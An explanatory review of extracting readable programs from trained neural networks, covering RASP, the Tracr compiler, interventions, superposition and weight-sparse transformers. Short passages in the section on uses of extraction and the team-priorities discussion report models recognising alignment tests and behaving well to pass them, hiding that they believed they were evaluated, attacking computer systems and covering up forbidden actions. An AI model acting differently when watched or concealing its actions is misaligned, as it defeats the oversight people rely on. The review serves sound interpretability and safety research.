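# Extracting the program a trained neural network runs, and testing the extraction on networks whose program is known

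## Networks, programs and what it means to extract one from the other

Program extraction, or decompilation, is the attempt to turn a trained neural network into a readable, runnable program that describes how the network computes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the field's goal to recovering source code from a compiled binary. But a binary usually started as source code that somebody wrote, and nobody wrote a program for an ordinary trained network. Developers design only the training process, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

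### Weights, activations and two kinds of network

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. A typical step takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. A unit that computes one such sum and applies the function to it is called a neuron, and its output, which varies with the input, is called its activation. For example, if a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2·3 − 4 = 2 and its activation is 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and its activation is 0.

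*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes training a network as fixing an architecture, meaning the form of each step, and then adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training usually scores only the outputs, so the numbers computed in between need not mean anything to a person.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It has a single list of numbers, the hidden state, and at each step it computes a new state from the old state and the next item:

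h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the item at step t, f is the nonlinear function, and the weights W, U and b are the same at every step. A recurrent network could compute what fraction of the items so far were the letter "x" by keeping two running counts in its state, one of x's and one of all items, and dividing the first by the second. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) note in *Thinking Like Transformers* that recurrent networks have a familiar counterpart in the finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them.

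The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, handles all positions of the input in parallel. It first turns each token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds the outputs of its attention heads and an MLP to that list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and later layers use it to access what earlier layers computed.

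Attention heads move information between positions. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query, a key and a value for every position. For each position, it scores the query against the keys at the positions available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately.

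### RASP, and one program run by hand

Weiss and her co-authors designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, to give transformers the kind of counterpart that recurrent networks already had. A RASP program starts from two sequences. One, `tokens`, holds the input, and the other, `indices`, holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Three operations do nearly all the work:

- An element-wise operation changes each entry on its own. On an input of length three, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3]. This corresponds to an MLP.
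- `select` compares every position with every other and records, in a grid of true and false values, which positions each one draws on. The grid corresponds to the pattern of shares in an attention head.
- `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence, and for each position averages the sequence over the selected positions. This corresponds to the weighted average that the head outputs.

In RASP, only `aggregate` combines values from different positions. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

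The following program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The first line is element-wise and marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it. The third takes the averages. On the input x a c x the run goes like this:

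| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions selected | Values averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The program comes from Weiss and colleagues, who call it `frac_prevs` and use it as a building block. A program can test for balanced brackets by subtracting the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, then checking that the difference never falls below zero and ends at exactly zero. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, with `frac_prevs` as the running example. In the compiled network, one MLP layer computes `is_x` and one attention head does the averaging.

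RASP suits a narrow range of tasks, such as counting, sorting and matching brackets, which people already know how to program. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it, and they think no other programming language would work either.

### Same outputs, same steps, short enough to read

One measure of an extracted program is behavioural match, the share of inputs on which it gives the same outputs as the network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a strict version, which counts an input as a match only if the program and network make the same prediction at every position scored in training. They require a match on at least 90% of inputs. Behavioural match compares the program with the network, not with the task's correct answers. If a network sorts 97 lists out of 100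 correctly, a program that sorts all 100 correctly matches it on only 97.

Behavioural match alone is easy to achieve, because the network's own arithmetic, written out line by line, already matches perfectly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this point about explanation generally, noting that the low-level facts about a network are all known but don't help people understand it. So the program must also be short enough to read, which makes an exact match harder. Huang and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about one of the transformer's components, a RASP-like program exists that reproduces a transformer's outputs exactly. But the program's size is exponential in the size of the transformer, and most of their method consists of cutting it down.

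A program can be short and give the right outputs but still describe a different computation from the network's. For example, two methods can sort the list c a b in different ways. The first ranks each letter by counting how many letters in the list come before it in the alphabet, so c has rank 2, a has rank 0 and b has rank 1. It then moves each letter to the position given by its rank. The second counts how often each letter of the alphabet occurs in the list, then writes the letters in alphabetical order, each as many times as it occurred. Both return a b c, and they agree on every list without repeated letters, even though they compute different intermediate values. With repeated letters, the first method would also need a rule for breaking ties.

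This happens in trained networks too. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP sorting program that needs two transformer layers, and then trained transformers on the same task. Two-layer networks averaged 99.8% accuracy. One-layer networks should have done worse if they were following the RASP program, but they averaged 99.0% with one attention head and 99.9% with two. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the input, as tallying requires, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that training had found a form of bucket sort, which sorts by tallying. They inferred this from the attention patterns and did not test it further, but a one-layer network is unlikely to have been running their two-layer program.

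Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, deliberately set up the same situation. They wrote six RASP programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They made 100 networks from each program, and all 600 scored above 96%, so accuracy was almost useless for telling which program a network ran. Sun and Toneva then compared the networks' internal activations, using a score that is near 1 when two groups of networks have activations too alike to tell apart and near 0 when the groups separate cleanly. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

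Mechanistic match is agreement between the program's intermediate steps and the network's own. Geiger and colleagues, who want to rule out "just-so" stories about networks, place it at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the machinery and the record of inputs and outputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its scale of claims about what a network represents. A substitute that preserves the network's behaviour ranks lower on the scale. An account ranks at the top if it correctly predicts how the network's internals and outputs respond to changes that were not used to build the account.

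### Interventions

Researchers check intermediate steps with interventions. They overwrite an activation while the network is running and let the rest of the computation continue, so any change in the output is caused by the overwrite.

Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure using a language model. In the clean run, the input is "The capital city of France is", and the model answers "Paris". In the corrupt run, "Italy" replaces "France", and the model answers "Rome". The researcher records the activations during both runs. The patch run repeats the clean run with one component's activation replaced by the one recorded in the corrupt run. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, the component was necessary for that answer, at least in part. The researcher can also put a single clean activation into the corrupt run. If this brings "Paris" back, the component is to some degree sufficient.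 The test detects only what differs between the two sentences, so it would miss a component that contributes the information that the answer is a city, since both answers are cities.

The value used to replace a component's activation matters. Zero is arbitrary and may put the network in a state that never arose in training. A drop in performance then shows little about the component. An average over many inputs can have the same problem. For example, if a component's activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average is at the centre, where no activation falls. Many researchers therefore prefer a value from a real run on another input.

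To apply the method to an extracted program, a researcher makes the same replacement in the program and in the network and compares the results. For example, when the fraction program runs on x a c x, overwriting `is_x` at position 0 with the value it would have if the first token were an "a" changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. If a network computes `is_x` at the place the researcher proposes, the corresponding replacement there must give the same four numbers. Replacements also distinguish the two sorting methods. Swapping the ranks of c and a in the ranking method gives c b a, which is out of order. No change to the tallies can produce an out-of-order output; setting the tally of a to 0 and that of c to 2, for instance, gives b c c, which has the wrong letters but is still in alphabetical order.

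Interventions are also the standard way to find a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. A circuit is less than a program because, as Huang and colleagues point out, circuits usually hold only for inputs of a particular length and wording, while a program should run on inputs of any length.

### Superposition

All this assumes that the researcher can find where a network stores a given variable. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per variable, but trained networks often don't follow it. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the dimensions are the numbers available to store features.

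Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which a network stores two features in one number. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other, and the number is the first minus the second. A positive number means the first is present, and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the difference is then zero and both appear absent. If each feature occurs with probability p, this happens with probability p², which is one input in ten thousand for features that each occur in one input in a hundred.

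Recovering the features requires a nonlinear step such as ReLU. The best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who tested this network for the features with a linear readout could easily conclude that neither was there.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with colours. They represent red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a mixture as the sum of its arrows. A dark red (one third red) then falls on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). If no mixture contains more than two of the three colours, each point represents only one mixture. So superposition works when few features are present at a time.

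In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small trained ReLU networks, where the features formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A variable in the program may have no neuron of its own, and overwriting one neuron may disturb several variables. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are stored along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each feature affects both neurons. These directions don't overlap, so a rotation can separate the features.

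### The testing problem

When someone extracts a short program from an ordinary trained network and its outputs match the network's, nobody has the correct program to compare it with. Sharkey and colleagues report that faithful explanations are often hard to distinguish from merely plausible ones, and they list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. In one case, people looked at the text that most strongly activated a given direction inside the language model BERT and had to say what the direction meant. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

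Plausibility is a poor guide to a network's program because the network may use a method no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A programmer would add the numbers and take the remainder. The transformer learned to use a Fourier transform, a way of breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The programmer's version would match the outputs of any network that does the task correctly, but it would not describe how this one computes them.

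Interventions rule out some candidate explanations, but they test only the steps and inputs that the researcher chose. Sun and Toneva observe that the field has no precise notion of what makes an interpretation valid. There are even proofs, covered in a later section, that several explanations can fit one network.

A network whose program is known in advance provides an answer against which to check an extraction method. Researchers can make such a network by computing its weights directly from a program, or by training it in the usual way with an added penalty whenever its internal steps depart from the program. They then run the extraction method on the weights and compare the result with the original program. *Tracr* likens interpretability research without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

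The same paper calls success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". Its compiler gives every variable its own set of dimensions, aligned with the neurons, so there is no superposition to untangle, and an extraction method could do well by relying on this layout. There is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it fails on such a network, but a method that succeeds must still be shown to work on trained weights.

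## What researchers want an extracted program for, and whether they need the whole of it

Some uses of an extracted program require only the right outputs, while others require the network's actual steps or an account of the whole network. Researchers disagree about whether a complete account is a sensible goal.

### Four uses and what they require

One use of an extracted program is to help identify troublesome inputs before anyone has thought of trying them. For a particular input, researchers can simply run the network to see what it does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) worked out how a small network that closes brackets in code counted the brackets, and used this to predict which inputs would fool it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes a simple test of whether such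 explanations are more informative about a model's behaviour than just reading the prompt. The test prompts would include gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and sequences with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

Prediction needs behavioural match on the new inputs, but researchers can measure the match only on inputs they have run. Their confidence about the rest has to come mostly from mechanistic match. For example, tests on lists without repeated letters could not show which of the two sorting methods in the previous section predicts the network's behaviour when a letter repeats. The program must also be simple enough to analyse. Otherwise researchers could find the troublesome inputs only by running the program on many inputs, which they could do with the network itself.

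Reading a network could also reveal unwanted behaviour that tests miss. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

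A program that only matched Sonnet 4.5's answers on the original tests would not help here, because it would have looked as harmless as the model did. Leo Gao, first author on the weight-sparse work, makes a similar point in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where he argues that a model's outward behaviour may not settle whether it is scheming. So the program has to follow the network's own steps and be readable. A program that covers one circuit can show that the network has a harmful step, but only one that covers the whole network can show that it has none.

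Max Tegmark and co-authors want to replace the network with code, which is a motive behind MIPS, a method covered in a later section that turns small recurrent networks into Python. Ordinary code can be formally verified, meaning someone can prove that it has a stated property on every possible input, such as always returning a sorted list. Code that replaces the network doesn't need to follow the network's steps or repeat its mistakes. But if the network stays in use, a proof about the code guarantees nothing about the network unless the two agree on every input, which is far stricter than the 90% match that Huang and colleagues require. Readability matters less here than for the other uses, though short code is easier to verify.

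Other researchers mainly want to know what algorithms networks learn in training. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers of all sizes learn the same small circuits, in which case researchers could study small, readable networks to learn what to look for in large ones. For this use, the extracted program must match the network's mechanism and be readable by people, but it doesn't have to cover the whole network. For example, the Fourier method for modular addition would be a discovery even if it were one circuit among thousands in a larger model.

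### Whether there is a short program to find

All four uses assume that the network's method is short enough to write down. The argument for this assumption is that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, a search through possible programs for one that fits a set of examples.

Modular addition is the best-known evidence. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a small transformer trained on part of the table of sums first memorises those sums and fails on the rest. Much later in training, it quite suddenly gets the unseen sums right as well. A group led by Neel Nanda worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned, using sums modulo 113. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, for a handful of different values of k. Its middle layers combine the positions of a and b so that their angles add. It then scores every possible answer c by adding up, over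 the values of k, terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. When c is wrong, the cosines take different values and partly cancel. The training examples contained only sums and their answers, so training must have produced the method.

There is also an indirect argument from the size of networks. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, any continuous method needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. With ε = 0.1 and r = 1, that is ten billion parameters for 10 inputs and ten billion times as many for 20. An image has far more inputs, yet networks learn to classify images. The functions they learn must therefore have some special structure, and one candidate is that they consist of small steps that build on one another,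 as programs do. This argument makes it likely that a compact method for the task exists, but not that a particular network's weights follow one that a person could read.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, found that several language models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic in a much less orderly way. The researchers gave the models problems with two numbers and used interventions to find the parts that produced the answers. About 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were enough to account for most of the accuracy. Most of these neurons followed simple rules, each responding to a pattern in the numbers and making certain answers more likely. The pattern could be the range a number fell in, its remainder on division, or its digits. For 47 + 36, one neuron might make answers in the 80s more likely and another might do the same for answers ending in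 3, so that together they would make 83 the most likely answer. Disabling the neurons for one kind of rule reduced accuracy more on problems where the rule applied than on others. The researchers called the result a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from an algorithm or a memorised table.

Later work on the same skill found more order. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models store numbers along a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line. They proposed that the models add by combining angles, much as the modular-addition network does, and supported this with interventions. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one estimating the rough size of a sum and the other working out its last digit. These accounts may partly describe the same calculation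 at different levels of detail. A circle of period ten tracks the last digit, so a neuron that seems to follow a rule about last digits could be part of a calculation with circles.

A bag of heuristics is still a program of sorts, a long list of rules whose results the network adds up. A researcher could use the full list to predict the network's outputs, but it would be hard to read and harder to prove anything about. It also wouldn't contain the method of carrying digits taught in schools, which the researcher might have hoped to find.

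Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They say researchers merely assume that AI reasoning happens through specific processes a person could grasp, and point out that people can't explain in detail how they make their own decisions. It may also be impossible to describe a terabyte of weights briefly enough for anyone to follow. Defenders of the program-synthesis view reply that researchers may be using the wrong tools. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running Atari games and failed to recover how it worked, so a failed search doesn't prove there is no program. But it doesn't make one more likely either, and the program-synthesis view is hard to test if its defenders can blame every failure on the tools.

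In late 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published new evidence on single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early examples of neurons with several unrelated jobs. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% were after some ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026),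 reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used, since descriptions that hold on familiar text may fail on new kinds of input.

A description of every neuron would not amount to a program, because a program also specifies how the parts combine. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why the weights can be a misleading guide to this. Features overlap in the residual stream because of superposition, so two features that never occur together in real text can have a strong connection between them. Such a connection looks like a step in the computation but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or even harmful. These connections would remain even if researchers had identified every feature perfectly.

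### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, get round this by training networks to have few connections. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Python code. At every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, starting with all the weights and gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many of those numbers.

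The study used 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an automatic search looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task to a fixed standard with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well. Performance dropped severely when the circuit was frozen and the rest of the network was left running, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

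In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 nonzero weights. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value, so the last position looks back to the opening mark and copies its type. In the style of RASP, this comes to roughly three lines:

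```
is_quote   = (tokens == '"') or (tokens == "'")
quote_type = (tokens == '"') - (tokens == "'")
close_with = aggregate(select(is_quote, 1, ==), quote_type)
```

If `close_with` is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single one.

Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the tokens so far, which is the fraction program from the previous section with "[" in place of "x". A second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. For illustration, after ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one open bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After forty tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the method misclassifies it as flat.

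Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the full network would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before it. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are good evidence for the account because the circuit was found using the original task and the failures appeared on inputs outside that task.

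The successes are small, however. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

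To explain models that already exist, the researchers tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one experiment, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

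Hand-picked circuits also don't show whether the rest of a sparse network is readable. Leo Gao has written that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights, including those of a sparse model trained on code. It could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, but not in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Explaining each weight separately still falls short of explaining what thousands of them do together.

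### Complete accounts or useful tools

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of understanding networks completely. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each print statement gives a few bits of possibly misleading information, while a proper debugger shows a programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

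He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and seeing whether its performance suffers, or by testing whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient. (The Alignment Research Center, whose tiny test networks are covered in a later section, instead judges an explanation by how well it lets someone estimate a network's accuracy without running it on samples.) Every existing technique scores zero by the strictest measures available, which shows how far the field is from a complete account of any model in wide use. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, and he suggests a near-term goal of a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

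One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. The reader added that answering even one question with certainty would not be much easier, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the system that might change the answer. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than those from other methods, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious. Another reader defended the ambition by arguing that simpler tools are limited. These tools look for a warning signal inside the model, and using that signal to correct the model makes it more likely to hide what the tool detects. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause instead.

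Nanda and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had pursued complete reverse-engineering but gave it up during 2025. They were disappointed by the progress, including their own. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one, so the intervention understates what the disabled part was doing. Another is that modern models work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. They acknowledged progress on networks designed to be interpretable but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models.

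Their main example of wasted effort is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these dictionaries reproduced activations, without knowing how a given error would affect anything they wanted to do. They learned more from trying to use the dictionaries. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on the features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best tool was a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The dictionaries were useful, however, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

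They therefore recommend choosing a concrete task that stands in for the real aim, trying the simplest method first, and judging all interpretability work by its results on such tasks. This leaves room for attempts to understand a mechanism, since one of their example tasks is designing adversarial inputs by hand to test an explanation, as Gao and colleagues did with brackets. They regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't ask others to stop pursuing it. A reader of their post objected that people who judge research by its foreseeable use would have rejected much of the best science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be used.

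Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of the stated reasons concern urgency. Developers have relied on reading models' output, including their written reasoning, and this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and finding out why often depends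 on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

The team has had more success with translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they checked these findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now support monitors in everyday use, though the team doesn't yet trust them as the main safeguard.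 The descriptions are useful for finding unwanted behaviour, but each one covers what the model represents at one moment and not how the model computed it, so nobody can run it as a program or prove anything about the model from it.

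## Tracr: turning a written program into transformer weights

Tracr, a compiler Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts a program written in RASP into transformer weights that carry it out, with no training. It also labels every part of the network it builds, so researchers can check an extraction method against the labels as well as the program.

### From program to weights

An ordinary compiler often turns source code into assembly language and then into machine code. Lindner and colleagues put a similar intermediate language, called Craft, between RASP and the weights. In Craft, every dimension of the residual stream has a name, such as `is_x`, and the compiler describes each part of the network by the named dimensions that part reads from and writes to.

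Tracr starts compiling a program by tracing it into a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with arrows coming in from the values it uses. In the fraction program from the first section, arrows run from `tokens` to `is_x`, and from `indices` and `is_x` to `fraction`.

Tracr then lists the values each node could take. The lists are finite because the user fixes a vocabulary and a maximum input length. With inputs of up to three tokens, for example, `fraction` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiled network therefore works only up to the chosen maximum length, even though a RASP program can describe a method for inputs of any length.

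Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. Tracr reserves them through the whole network, even if only one layer uses the variable. How many directions a variable needs depends on its encoding:

- A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the rest. If there are four positions, numbered from 0, then position 2 is [0, 0, 1, 0].
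- A numerical variable has a single direction, and its value is the size of the number stored there. Position 2 is simply 2.

The programmer chooses between the categorical and numerical encodings, and categorical is the default. Tracr's attention heads can match queries and keys only if both are categorical, but averaging generally requires numerical values. For example, the average of positions 0 and 2 is 1 in the numerical encoding, but in the categorical encoding it is [1/2, 0, 1/2, 0], which doesn't stand for any position. A head can therefore move a categorical variable only if it never selects more than one token at a time.

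Tracr next translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Element-wise operations become MLPs. For categorical variables, the MLP is a lookup table. An operation on two variables needs an entry for every pair of values, so two variables with ten values each need 100 entries. For numerical variables, the MLP's first layer sorts the input into narrow ranges around the values Tracr has listed, and its second layer gives the output for each range. A `select` and its `aggregate` together become an attention head, in which one matrix determines which positions to draw on and another determines what to move.

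Tracr then has to fit the parts into a transformer, where attention and MLP layers alternate and nothing can run before its inputs are ready. It finds the longest chain of operations leading to each part, and puts parts that don't depend on each other in the same layer where it can. A program that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones needs no more layers than the fraction program, because the two fractions can be computed in parallel. The method relies on rules of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.

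Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices. The result is a standard transformer, except that it has no layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in most trained transformers.

### The fraction program, compiled

The compiled fraction program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including one for each token in the vocabulary, one for each position and a constant that always equals 1. The other two are `is_x` and the result, both numerical. For the input x a c x, the main directions end up as follows:

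| Direction | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input embedding |
| `tokens:a` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input embedding |
| `tokens:c` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input embedding |
| `indices:0` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input embedding |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input embedding |
| `indices:2` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input embedding |
| `indices:3` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input embedding |
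| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | first MLP |
| `fraction` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | second attention layer |

The network has two attention layers and two MLPs, but only two of these four layers change the residual stream. The first attention layer is there only because the architecture has to begin with one, and it leaves the stream unchanged. The first MLP reads the token directions and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer computes the averages and writes the result, and the last MLP does nothing.

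The working attention head has to make each position select itself and everything before it. Its query-key matrix therefore has a 1 wherever the key's position is no later than the query's, and a 0 elsewhere. Tracr multiplies these entries by 100. The head also needs somewhere to look when a program selects no positions at all, because attention weights always add up to one. Tracr puts a start marker at the beginning of every input for this purpose and gives it a score of 50, halfway between selected and unselected. The scores for x a c x are then:

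| Query position | Start marker | 0 (x) | 1 (a) | 2 (c) | 3 (x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x) | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (a) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (c) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 (x) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Attention converts scores to weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials in its row. In the row for c, the three selected positions get a weight of 1/3 each, and the start marker gets a negligible weight, e^(−50) times as much as any of them. The head then averages `is_x` over the three positions, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and writes the result into `fraction`. If a row had no selected positions, the marker's score of 50 would be so far above the other scores, all 0, that the head would attend only to the marker.

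Anyone who has the labels can read the program directly from these matrices, and even without labels, a researcher could guess a good deal about it from the triangle of ones.

### Counting, sorting and combined conditions

RASP also has an operation, `selector_width`, that counts how many positions each position selects. An attention head can't output a count directly, because it only takes averages. Tracr therefore makes the head always attend to the start marker along with the selected positions, and gives the marker the value 1 and every other token the value 0. If a position selects w positions, the head outputs x = 1/(1 + w) there, and the next MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1.

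The method of sorting by rank from the first section uses this. In the list c a b, the letter c selects the two letters that come before it in the alphabet, so the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP turns this into 2, the rank of c. A second attention layer then moves the letters into sorted order. To handle repeated items, a longer version of the program adds a small multiple of each item's position to the item before ranking, so no two are equal.

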